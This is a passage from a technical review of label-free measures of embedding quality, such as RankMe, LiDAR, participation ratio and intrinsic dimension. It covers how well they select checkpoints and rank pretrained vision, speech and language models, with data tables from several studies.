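| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 53.4% | 53.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 48.7% | 51.5% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
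| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

In the I-JEPA grid search, RankMe picked a model nearly 14 points below the best. It did worst when Thilak and colleagues varied how much of the image I-JEPA had to predict at once, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 compared with 0.79 for LiDAR. Computing RankMe on altered images closed much of the overall gap with LiDAR and selected the same model, so LiDAR's advantage in that experiment may owe much to the altered images as well as to its matrix.

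RankMe's original test used other methods and projector outputs, so these results don't contradict it. In I-JEPA and data2vec, the part after the encoder predicts hidden patches and doesn't work like an ordinary projector, so Thilak and colleagues applied RankMe to the encoder. But for SimCLR they followed the original procedure, and RankMe still picked a model 2.7 points below the best.

The random search drew 20 sets of hyperparameters, changing several at once. RankMe on altered images had the highest tau, 0.90, yet the model it ranked first was almost 16 points below the best. Tau measures agreement over the whole list, but a developer keeps only the top-ranked model. With 20 models, a measure that put the tenth-best first and ordered the rest perfectly would still have a tau of 0.91.

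LiDAR also requires choosing which network and which features to compute it on, which is hard to do without labels. In the random search, LiDAR computed on the teacher picked a model with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the student version. In the grid search, the teacher version did worse, at 65.1% against 67.9%. For VICReg, LiDAR worked best on encoder features and much worse on projector outputs. Thilak and colleagues report that it can even correlate negatively with accuracy when VICReg's projector outputs have many dimensions.

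The choice of features also matters for RankMe. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation Reveal About a Neural Network?* (2026) tested it on encoders trained on handwritten digits with BYOL, its relative SimSiam, VICReg and SimCLR. RankMe's average rank correlation with linear-probe accuracy was 0.52 for one set of features and 0.32 for another. The configurations chosen using RankMe were on average 1.46 points below the best with the first set and 4.00 points below with the second.

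### Choosing when to stop

Even a well-chosen run can get worse if it trains for too long. Effective rank would be especially useful if it could show when to stop, since testing every checkpoint with a probe takes a lot of compute.

In the I-JEPA runs that Thilak and colleagues plotted, RankMe rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the best accuracy came far from the highest rank. LiDAR started low and followed accuracy more closely. For VICReg, they compared different runs at the same epoch. Between epochs 20 and 100, RankMe's Spearman correlation with accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.32, while LiDAR's rose from 0.70 to 0.92. RankMe was least useful for the finished models, which are what a developer usually compares.

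In *FinRegimeBench*, Han and Qu (2026) tested effective rank as a stopping signal for networks trained on financial data. They extended training for five networks and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well clusters of the features matched labelled market periods. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random clusters. In all five networks, it fell by at least 0.02 from its peak without effective rank dropping more than 5%. For one VICReg variant, the index fell by 0.128 while effective rank fell by only 4.3%.

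Stopping training when effective rank first fell below 99% of its peak was no more reliable than keeping the last checkpoint. Han and Qu conclude that effective rank can filter out collapsed networks but is of limited use for choosing a checkpoint. They ran each network only once and measured clustering instead of probe accuracy, so this is modest evidence.

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) used synthetic images to test directly whether such signals reveal a loss of learned information. A simulator of particle showers in a detector generated each image from three factors: the particle's energy and two coordinates for the shape of the shower. The two training views shared all three factors and differed only in the random positions of the individual energy deposits, so a network did not need to discard any factor to make the views agree.

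Kakati trained small vision transformers with 96 features using LeJEPA, a 2025 method by Balestriero and LeCun. The default runs lasted 300 epochs, each with 64,000 new image pairs. At every saved checkpoint, Kakati froze the encoder and used ridge regressions to predict the two shape coordinates and the log of the energy from its features. Kakati calls the average R² on separate images readability. It measures the average share of the three factors' variance that the regressions recover.

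In nine of the ten default runs, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Across the 28 declining runs that Kakati used to test checkpoint selection, readability peaked at a median of 0.97 and ended at 0.77. The training loss kept falling over the same period.

The measures of spread mostly rose in the 13 declining runs that Kakati checked in detail. Between a checkpoint before the decline and the final one, RankMe on encoder features rose in all 13. After centring, RankMe and the participation ratio each rose in 11. The mean direction was the largest in these features, and its share fell during training, but this doesn't explain the whole rise, because both measures rose in most runs even after centring.

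Spread can rise in this way because the encoder lost only one combination of the factors. In each of the 13 runs, two other combinations stayed almost perfectly readable. Suppose, for example, that the covariance eigenvalues are 10, 1, 1 and 1, and that one of the directions with eigenvalue 1 carries the combination the encoder will lose. If noise of the same variance replaces that combination and the largest eigenvalue falls to 5, the participation ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.3.

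Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals, including RankMe, LiDAR and the loss, in runs that declined and runs that did not. Eight of the signals, including RankMe, had better values in the declining runs at every checkpoint after the decline began. The two groups had different mixtures of settings, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the changes within each run.

In all 28 runs, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Its median loss of readability compared with the best checkpoint was 0.21, the same as for the last checkpoint. LiDAR had the same median loss and picked an earlier checkpoint in only one run. α-ReQ tended to pick early checkpoints, whose loss was small in declining runs but slightly larger than the last checkpoint's in the others.

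Looking for sudden changes in the signals did little better. Kakati applied three standard alarm methods to each signal and counted alarms within ten epochs of the start of a decline. The best combinations of signal and method detected 9 of 26 declines, and the best for RankMe detected 6. Some of the most successful combinations also raised alarms in several runs that did not decline.

One version of LiDAR caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in 13 runs, but Kakati had created it by mistake. The views in each group shared the particle's energy but not the shape of the shower, so the groups differed mainly in energy, and the largest eigenvalue tracked how well the features encoded it. As that eigenvalue fell, the spectrum became more even and LiDAR rose. The alarm worked because it responded to a change in either direction, but someone using LiDAR as a quality score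 would have read the decline as an improvement. Building those groups also requires knowing the factors in advance, and a developer working with photographs would not know them.

The declines don't seem to come from the choice of probe, because nonlinear probes showed them too, but they do depend on the training task. No run declined when the two views had only partly matching shape coordinates, and none of ten runs of a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs hidden parts of an image, declined either. The declines show that rising spread isn't reliable evidence that an encoder is still improving. However, these results come from one image generator, small encoders and a reduced version of LeJEPA, so it is hard to say how common such declines are in ordinary training.

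### Losses that already reward spread

Some training methods include a reward for spread in the loss. Measuring the spread of their projector outputs then partly repeats what the loss already shows. VICReg is the clearest case. For d projector outputs, its loss combines the squared distance between the two views with two penalties:

v = (1/d) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − √Varᵢ) and c = (1/d) Σ Cov²ᵢⱼ, summed over i ≠ j.

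The variance penalty v discourages outputs with a standard deviation below 1, and the covariance penalty c discourages redundancy between outputs. If every output has variance 1, the trace of the covariance matrix is d and the sum of its squared entries is d + dc. The participation ratio is therefore

PR = d² / (d + dc) = d / (1 + c).

In this case the participation ratio of the projector outputs contains exactly the same information as the covariance penalty. With 2048 outputs and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, c is about 20.5 and the participation ratio is only 95. RankMe has no formula this simple, but on centred outputs it is also highest when c is zero and the variances are equal.

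This makes RankMe a questionable way to choose VICReg's loss weights. Giving the covariance penalty more weight tends to lower c and so raise the measured spread, even if the views agree less. In the extreme case, a network's projector outputs could be perfectly spread but useless because they don't agree between views. Garrido and colleagues observed some degenerate runs at full rank. Their rule for ties, which is to choose the weight where RankMe first levels off, offers some protection.

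In *Barlow Twins*, Zbontar, Jing and colleagues train on the correlations between the projector outputs for two views. Their loss pushes each output's correlation with its counterpart in the other view towards 1 and all the other correlations towards 0. If the loss reached zero, each standardised output would be identical across the two views and uncorrelated with the other outputs, so the participation ratio of the standardised outputs would be d. A high participation ratio in a Barlow Twins run therefore shows mainly that training has achieved part of its stated aim.

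LeJEPA goes further and pushes the whole distribution of projector outputs towards a standard normal. Its regulariser, SIGReg, projects the outputs onto many random lines and compares the distribution along each line with a normal curve. Effective rank and participation ratio are both at their maximum for a standard normal distribution. In Kakati's runs, which had 16 projector outputs, median RankMe was above 15.9 both before the decline and at the end. This was so close to the maximum of 16 that RankMe could hardly distinguish good checkpoints from bad ones.

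Computing the measure on encoder features avoids most directly repeating what the losses optimize, because these losses apply only to the projector outputs. But RankMe computed on encoder features still rose in all 13 of the runs Kakati checked closely. Kakati says that Balestriero and LeCun report a correlation between LeJEPA's own loss and linear-probe accuracy across training configurations. That correlation may hold even though the loss doesn't reveal a decline within one run. Raising SIGReg's weight from 0.02 to the recommended 0.05 reduced the number of declining runs from nine in ten to three in ten. In those three, the loss still fell and RankMe still rose.

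## Do the measures rank different pretrained vision models?

Developers who need frozen features can often download one of the hundreds of trained vision networks in public repositories instead of training their own. A label-free measure that ranked these networks correctly would let developers choose one without labelling images for each new task. But the networks differ in architecture, training data and number of features, and each of these can change effective rank without changing accuracy.

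### A comparison of 260 networks

Arputharaj and colleagues compared 209 networks trained on labels, 32 trained by self-supervision and 19 trained by both. The networks have between 256 and 4,920 encoder features. They gave each network the closed-form linear test and the one-nearest-neighbour test, which compares features by cosine similarity. The six main datasets cover everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), food (Food-101), flowers (Flowers-102), scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

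Many of the networks are closely related. For example, 18 are ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. Counting these as independent evidence would make any correlation look too certain. The study therefore grouped networks with the same base architecture, number of features and type of training, and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole groups 1,000 times.

The table gives Spearman correlations with accuracy across all 260 networks.

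| Dataset | Linear: RankMe | Linear: RankMe/d | Linear: stable rank | Neighbour: RankMe | Neighbour: RankMe/d | Neighbour: stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Food-101 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.60 |
| Places-365 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
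| EuroSAT | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.26 | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

RankMe correlates positively with accuracy, but too weakly to be useful for choosing a network. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.46 would mean that, in a random pair of networks, the one with the higher RankMe is more accurate about 66% of the time. A correlation of 0.09 would lower that to 53%.

Dividing RankMe by the number of features, d, changes its correlation with accuracy on EuroSAT from 0.42 to −0.55. The sign can reverse when RankMe grows more slowly than d. Suppose one network has 500 features and a RankMe of 400, and a more accurate one has 2,000 features and a RankMe of 1,000. The more accurate network has the higher RankMe, but its RankMe is only 50% of d, compared with 80% for the other.

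The weak linear correlations don't seem to come from the closed-form classifier. For about 120 of the networks, Arputharaj and colleagues also trained a linear probe by gradient descent for 100 epochs. RankMe's correlation with the probe's accuracy was 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and 0.20 on ImageNet, compared with 0.24 and 0.22 for the closed-form classifier.

The classifier may matter more on small datasets. On DTD, a set of texture photographs, RankMe had a correlation of −0.40 with linear accuracy but 0.53 with nearest-neighbour accuracy. DTD's official training split has only 1,880 images, and a least-squares classifier with almost no penalty is most sensitive to noise when it has about as many features as training images. Among networks with 961 to 1,792 features, where a higher RankMe tends to mean a width closer to 1,880, the correlation was −0.79 with linear accuracy and 0.05 with nearest-neighbour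 accuracy. The negative correlation on DTD therefore probably comes from a weakness of the linear classifier and is not evidence that spread is harmful.

*Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023), an earlier study, compared the embedding spread of supervised networks with the networks' own ImageNet accuracy. It measured spread on ImageNet's training images for over 30 networks and on its validation images for over 1,000. Neither RankMe nor RankMe/d, which the paper introduced, predicted accuracy in either test, but stable rank did in both. The later study of 260 networks also found RankMe to be a poor guide, but there stable rank had a correlation of only 0.10 with linear accuracy on ImageNet.

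α-ReQ did no better. Its proposed ideal is a spectrum that decays with an exponent of 1, but among networks with exponents below 1, those closer to 1 were less accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365. The result also depended on which eigenvalues went into the fit. On Flowers-102, a different choice of range changed the correlation between the exponent and accuracy from 0.31 to −0.29.

### Architecture and width

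RankMe seems to predict linear accuracy much better when the networks share an architecture. The next table gives the correlation between the two within four architectures and within four bands of width (the number of features). ConvNeXt, RegNet and ResNet are convolutional architectures, and ViT is the vision transformer.

| Dataset | ConvNeXt | RegNet | ResNet | ViT | Up to 520 features | 521–960 | 961–1,792 | Over 1,792 |
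|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.18 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Food-101 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.41 | −0.36 | −0.05 | −0.36 | 0.23 |
| Places-365 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| EuroSAT | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.04 | −0.28 | −0.57 | 0.05 |

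Within an architecture, 23 of the 24 correlations are statistically significant; the exception is for ViTs on ImageNet. All 24 are significant on the nearest-neighbour test.

Pooling architectures can hide correlations like these if one architecture has higher RankMe at the same accuracy. Suppose four networks of one architecture have RankMe values of 100, 200, 300 and 400 and accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. Four networks of another architecture have values of 500, 600, 700 and 800 and accuracies of 68%, 73%, 78% and 83%. The rank correlation is 1 within each architecture but only 0.29 across all eight networks. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore advise against ranking different architectures together.

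However, much of the correlation within an architecture may come from width. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have 512 features, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have 2,048, so a RankMe above 512 can only come from one of the two larger networks, which tend to be more accurate. The RegNets range from 368 features and about 3 million parameters to 4,920 features and 277 million parameters. Dividing their RankMe by the number of features changes its correlation with CIFAR-100 accuracy from 0.90 to −0.54.

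The right half of the table supports this explanation. Only five of those 24 correlations are significant. Two are negative, and the three positive ones are all in the widest band, which still covers a large range of widths. RankMe does slightly better on the nearest-neighbour test, with seven significant correlations, all positive and between 0.33 and 0.44.

The width bands are inconclusive because each one mixes architectures, which could hide a correlation as in the eight-network example. A cleaner test would compare networks with the same architecture and width, such as the 18 ResNet-50s, but the published tables split the networks by only one property at a time. Until someone runs that test, developers should assume that RankMe partly measures network size within an architecture, and they can find the size without processing any images.

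### Self-supervised and supervised networks

Splitting the networks by type of training changes the picture again. These are the nearest-neighbour correlations.

| Dataset | Self-supervised: RankMe | Self-supervised: RankMe/d | Supervised: RankMe | Supervised: RankMe/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Food-101 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.62 | −0.15 |
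| Flowers-102 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.45 | −0.37 |
| Places-365 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| EuroSAT | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | −0.33 |

RankMe/d correlates well with frozen-feature accuracy among self-supervised networks on three datasets, but has little or no positive correlation among supervised ones. Undivided RankMe shows the reverse pattern. Across all the networks, RankMe/d has a correlation of 0.14 on CIFAR-100, which describes neither group well. It is closer to the supervised result because supervised networks make up 80% of the pool.

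The difference is likely because width is a poor guide to quality among self-supervised networks. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026), a study of intrinsic dimension, reports linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 80.4% for a small DINOv2 transformer with 384 features and 73.0% for a VICReg ResNet-50 with 2,048. The transformer's RankMe can't exceed 384, which puts it at a large disadvantage unless RankMe is divided by width. Dividing by width removes that disadvantage, but among supervised networks it also removes the useful link between width and size.

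The correlation of 0.80 should be read with some caution. It comes from 32 networks, many of them from a few families such as DINOv2, DINOv3 and VICReg, so RankMe/d may be separating families more than ranking the networks within them. At least two sizes of DINOv2 appear to be included twice, under different repository names, and at least three of the 32 networks had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. On the linear test, RankMe/d's correlation was lower on CIFAR-100, at 0.61, and close to zero on Flowers-102 and EuroSAT.

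### Intrinsic dimension as a rival measure

Low intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor across all 260 networks. Arputharaj and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each embedding and its two nearest neighbours. On a D-dimensional surface with locally even density, the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first with probability x^(−D), so the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/D). This median is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. They estimated D as 1 divided by the average logarithm of the distance ratio.

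Its correlation with linear accuracy was negative on all six datasets, from −0.18 on Places-365 to −0.76 on Flowers-102, and the nearest-neighbour results were similar. Network size explains only part of this. After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation was still −0.67 on ImageNet and −0.43 on CIFAR-100, but it disappeared on Places-365. Among ResNets, the correlation was not significant on four of the six datasets, and among self-supervised networks on EuroSAT, the nearest-neighbour correlation was positive (+0.52).

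Mordacq and colleagues applied a different estimator to 33 self-supervised and vision-language networks. It builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the embeddings, and measures how the tree's total length grows with the number of embeddings n. If the embeddings lie on a curve, extra points barely lengthen the tree. If they lie on a flat surface, neighbouring points are about 1/√n apart, so n links have a total length of about √n. In D dimensions the length grows as n^((D−1)/D), so D = 1/(1 − m), where m is the slope of log length against log n.

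They avoid the two-neighbour method because it can fail on very regular data. If points lie evenly along a helix, each has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. The ratio of those distances is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the estimated dimension is infinite, although the true dimension is 1. Self-supervised losses push embeddings apart, so the embeddings may well be spaced more regularly than the method assumes.

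Across the 33 networks, the Spearman correlation between intrinsic dimension and linear-probe accuracy was close to −0.8 on ImageNet, SUN397 and two versions of iNaturalist. On ImageNet it was −0.74, while the correlation for RankMe was 0.49. Width again distorted RankMe. The largest DINOv3 network, with seven billion parameters, stood out for its RankMe, but its accuracy of 88.4% was close to the 87.2% of the much smaller ViT-L version. Intrinsic dimension was least reliable for vision-language models such as CLIP.

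Mordacq and colleagues explain their result with an error bound proportional to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of labelled examples. The distance from a new embedding to its nearest training example is typically of this order. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, N^(−1/D) is 0.25 for D = 10 and 0.50 for D = 20. The bound applies to networks that fit every training label exactly, and it doesn't determine the error of any particular network.

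Intrinsic dimension avoids the linear-map objection to effective rank. Stretching a surface doesn't change how many coordinates are needed to describe it, although it can change estimates from a finite sample. But the shuffling thought experiment still applies, so a low intrinsic dimension can't guarantee good features either.

Mordacq and colleagues also compared the measures on sets of training runs. The table shows the ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, in per cent, of the run selected using each measure from all the runs in a set. Of the three measures, only LiDAR needs the altered views used in training.

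| Runs | Worst | Best | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR | Chosen by lowest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ViT-S | 48.4 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-B | 49.0 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

RankMe selected the best VICReg run, while intrinsic dimension selected one 3.6 points worse. On I-JEPA, the run RankMe selected was 4.6 points below the best, and the one intrinsic dimension selected was only 0.1 below. The average shortfall over the four sets was 2.8 points for RankMe and 2.0 for intrinsic dimension, a small difference for so few comparisons. Each measure also selected a very poor run for one of the models when only the learning rate varied. For VICReg, intrinsic dimension selected a run at 62.3%, almost the worst available, while RankMe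 selected the best at 66.5%. For I-JEPA, RankMe selected the worst run at 61.9%, while intrinsic dimension selected the best at 66.4%.

### How low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank fit together

It may seem contradictory that accuracy tends to rise with effective rank and fall with intrinsic dimension. The two can go together if the embeddings lie on a curved surface. Let t be an angle drawn evenly from a full circle, and give it the embedding

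(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt).

A single number, t, determines the whole embedding, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 for any k. But the 2k features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/2, so the entropy effective rank, participation ratio and RankMe all equal 2k. With k = 50, the embeddings lie on a one-dimensional curve that spans 100 dimensions. Adding another 100 features for a second, independent angle gives a curved surface with intrinsic dimension 2 and effective rank 200.

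The bending can help a linear probe. Suppose the circle consists of ten equal arcs that alternate between two classes. With k = 1 the embeddings form a circle in a plane. A straight line crosses it at most twice, so a linear probe can classify no more than 60% of the points correctly. With k = 5 one of the features is sin 5t, which is positive throughout one class and negative throughout the other, so a linear probe can classify every point correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier with plenty of examples does well in both cases, because only embeddings near the ends of the arcs have neighbours from the wrong class.

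Something similar may happen in real training. Mordacq and colleagues found that as a DINO network trained and its accuracy improved, its intrinsic dimension fell while its RankMe rose. They suggest that a large gap between the two indicates curvature. But the gap can't measure curvature alone, because unequal variances lower effective rank without changing the curvature.

### How much of the evidence concerns participation ratio

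Most of these results are for RankMe. None of the three comparisons above reports participation ratio by name, but two of them include a measure called Self-Cluster that is almost the same thing. Tsitsulin and colleagues designed it to show how far embeddings are from an even spread over a sphere. The calculation scales the N embeddings to length 1, without centring them, and adds up the squared dot products of all N² pairs. If that sum is Q, then

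Self-Cluster = (Q − E) / (N² − E), where E = N + N(N − 1)/d

is the value of Q expected for an even spread. (The published formulas leave out the square in Q, but N² is the maximum only with the square included.) The uncentred participation ratio of the same embeddings is PR = N²/Q. Substituting this gives, for large N,

Self-Cluster ≈ (1/PR − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

Self-Cluster is therefore about 0 when the participation ratio equals d, and 1 when the ratio is 1. It ranks networks of equal width in exactly the opposite order to the participation ratio. When widths differ, two networks can be ranked in the same order by both measures, but only if their ratios are fairly close. So reversing the sign of Self-Cluster's correlations in the 260-network study shows roughly how well this version of the participation ratio would have done.

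| Dataset | Self-supervised, linear | Self-supervised, neighbour | Supervised, linear | Supervised, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Food-101 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Places-365 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| EuroSAT | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

Among self-supervised networks, these correlations are higher than RankMe's on every dataset except EuroSAT, where RankMe's is higher on the linear test. Among supervised networks, they are close to zero on the linear test. The nearest-neighbour correlations may be inflated because that test and Self-Cluster both use cosine similarities between uncentred features, so Arputharaj and colleagues base most of their conclusions about Self-Cluster on the linear test.

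It is unclear how much of this would hold if the embeddings were centred, because a long mean embedding can dominate the uncentred ratio. Stable rank uses the centred covariance, and its correlations with linear accuracy among the same self-supervised networks were 0.37 to 0.89, so the mean probably doesn't explain the whole result.

There may also be a problem with the supervised ViTs, many of which had a Self-Cluster close to 1. Arputharaj and colleagues say they used the class token, a single summary vector, as the features of every ViT. But nearly all the supervised ViTs in their list have "gap" in their names, short for global average pooling, so their classifiers use an average over image patches instead. If the study took the class token from these networks, it may have measured a vector that hardly varies between images and that the network's own classifier never used.

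Outside vision, participation ratio doesn't always correlate positively with accuracy. Tsitsulin and colleagues tested embeddings of the nodes in nine graphs, such as networks of citations between papers. They removed edges to make the graphs less informative and tracked how accurately a classifier labeled the nodes. Self-Cluster's average correlation with accuracy was 0.55 when they removed edges at random and 0.60 when they kept the graph connected, so a lower participation ratio went with higher accuracy. RankMe's average correlation was 0.45 in the first case and −0.47 in the second.

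The most direct test of participation ratio comes from neuroscience. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, computed it for 568 layers of convolutional networks, mostly ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The set included supervised, self-supervised and untrained networks. They computed each ratio from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging each feature over the whole image.

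They then used the features of each layer to predict the responses of 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that supports object recognition. This is much like a linear probe, with brain activity in place of labels. Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted the responses to new images better. The relation held even when they compared the same layer in different networks, which keeps both depth and the number of features fixed. They found a similar relation in human brain scans, weaker ones in several other visual areas, and none in the monkeys' primary visual cortex. In the best layers, the i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/i, so the variance was still far from evenly spread.

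Elmoznino and Bonner also ran a test closer to ordinary classification, using 50 object categories that none of the networks had trained on. They averaged the features of 50 images per category and assigned each new image to the category with the closest average. Layers with higher participation ratios were substantially more accurate. This fits the few-shot formula of Sorscher and colleagues, in which a higher ratio within each class reduces error, although Elmoznino and Bonner measured the ratio across a whole set of photographs. Depth and training could explain part of the result, because the ratio was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones and tended to rise with depth.

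Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing these values across very different architectures. A preprint by Conwell and colleagues made such a comparison, across convolutional networks, transformers and other designs, and found no correlation between dimensionality and how well a network predicted responses in visual cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner attribute this partly to the mixed architectures and partly to the calculation, which treated each feature at each position in the image as a separate coordinate. In their own networks, that version of the measure also predicted brain responses less well.

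## Results for language, speech and video models

The vision studies mostly compared networks after training, using one set of features from each. Studies of speech, language and video models also compare checkpoints of one model as it trains, or layers of one trained model. Effective rank can predict accuracy in one of these comparisons but not in another. Suppose that, during training, it rises from 200 to 300 in a model's third layer and from 400 to 500 in its ninth, while accuracy rises by 20 points in both. Sorting each layer's checkpoints by effective rank then also sorts them by accuracy. But if the third layer is always more accurate than the ninth, choosing the layer with the higher effective rank gives the less accurate one. A developer can't use either result to choose between two separately trained models.

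The studies also try to predict different outcomes. Some report the performance of a classifier trained on frozen features, while others report the whole model's loss or its performance after fine-tuning, which changes the features. Loss and fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence about linear probes and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Checkpoints of one model

Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024) tested RankMe on HuBERT in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*. HuBERT is a network that learns from unlabelled speech by predicting which cluster of sounds each hidden stretch of a recording belongs to. The researchers trained nine versions, varying the number of clusters and how much of the recording was hidden, and saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps up to 300,000. At each checkpoint, they took the 768-dimensional embeddings from four layers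 and trained a separate downstream model on them for each of four tasks.

HuBERT produces a sequence of vectors for each recording. Aldeneh and colleagues summed these vectors to get one embedding per recording, then computed RankMe on the embeddings of 10,000 recordings. Summing, unlike averaging, tends to give longer recordings embeddings with larger norms, and so more influence on the result.

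The table gives Kendall's tau between RankMe and performance. The two phoneme tasks involve identifying speech sounds, one in LibriSpeech, the training corpus, and the other in TIMIT, a different corpus.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | All four layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes, LibriSpeech | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Phonemes, TIMIT | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
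| Spoken keywords | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Speaker identity | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

A tau of 0.75 means that RankMe and performance put 87.5% of pairs of checkpoints in the same order, and a tau of 0.34 means 67%. The correlations are positive for every task and layer, but training time may explain much of them, because RankMe rose throughout training and performance usually does as well. With nine versions and 15 checkpoints each, about 94% of the pairs within a layer differ in training steps. The number of steps might therefore predict performance just as well as RankMe.

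These results support using RankMe to check that a HuBERT run is making progress, but they don't show that a developer can use it to pick the best of the nine versions. At the last checkpoint, layer 9 had a RankMe of 441 in one version and 608 in another, but the version with the highest RankMe in layer 9 was not always the one with the highest in layer 3. The developer's choice could therefore depend on which layer they measured.

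In language models, spread doesn't rise steadily with training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied Pythia and OLMo-2, two model families with published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers used the last-layer embedding of the final token in each of 15,000 texts. They call their measure RankMe but compute it from covariance eigenvalues, so it is the entropy effective rank.

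Training loss fell almost steadily, while effective rank dropped sharply as the learning rate ramped up, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. During the growth phase, the models' predictions more closely matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in the final phase, when effective rank was falling.

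Li and colleagues also correlated effective rank with accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, across each model's checkpoints. All six correlations were negative, from −0.62 to −0.89. The models answered the questions directly, without a classifier trained on their embeddings, so this isn't a frozen-feature test. The sign also depends on which checkpoints are included, because SciQ accuracy improved both while effective rank was growing and while it was falling. The correlation would be positive for the growth phase alone and negative for the final phase alone.

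The speech and language results need not conflict, because HuBERT's RankMe was still rising when training stopped, whereas the language models' effective rank had already peaked. In the I-JEPA vision runs that Thilak and colleagues plotted, RankMe also rose and then fell. A developer can't tell if a model is improving just from whether its effective rank is rising or falling.

Li and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in effective rank in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the next token. Its singular values grew in proportion to their own size, as in the two-layer networks of Jing and colleagues. The model first separated the common classes, which raised effective rank. It had fewer feature dimensions than classes, so the rare classes had to share directions already in use. The largest direction then grew fastest, and effective rank fell.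 Effective rank did not fall when all classes were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions. With squared error instead, it rose and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions for a fall, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the embedding dimension.

To find out which directions matter, Li and colleagues removed some of them from the embeddings and tested the models on SciQ again.

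| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the ten directions with the most variance are neither necessary nor sufficient for answering the questions. This is a problem for participation ratio, which depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. But the comparison is uneven, because keeping only ten directions in Pythia-1B discards about 2,000 others. Keeping ten directions with less variance might give no higher accuracy.

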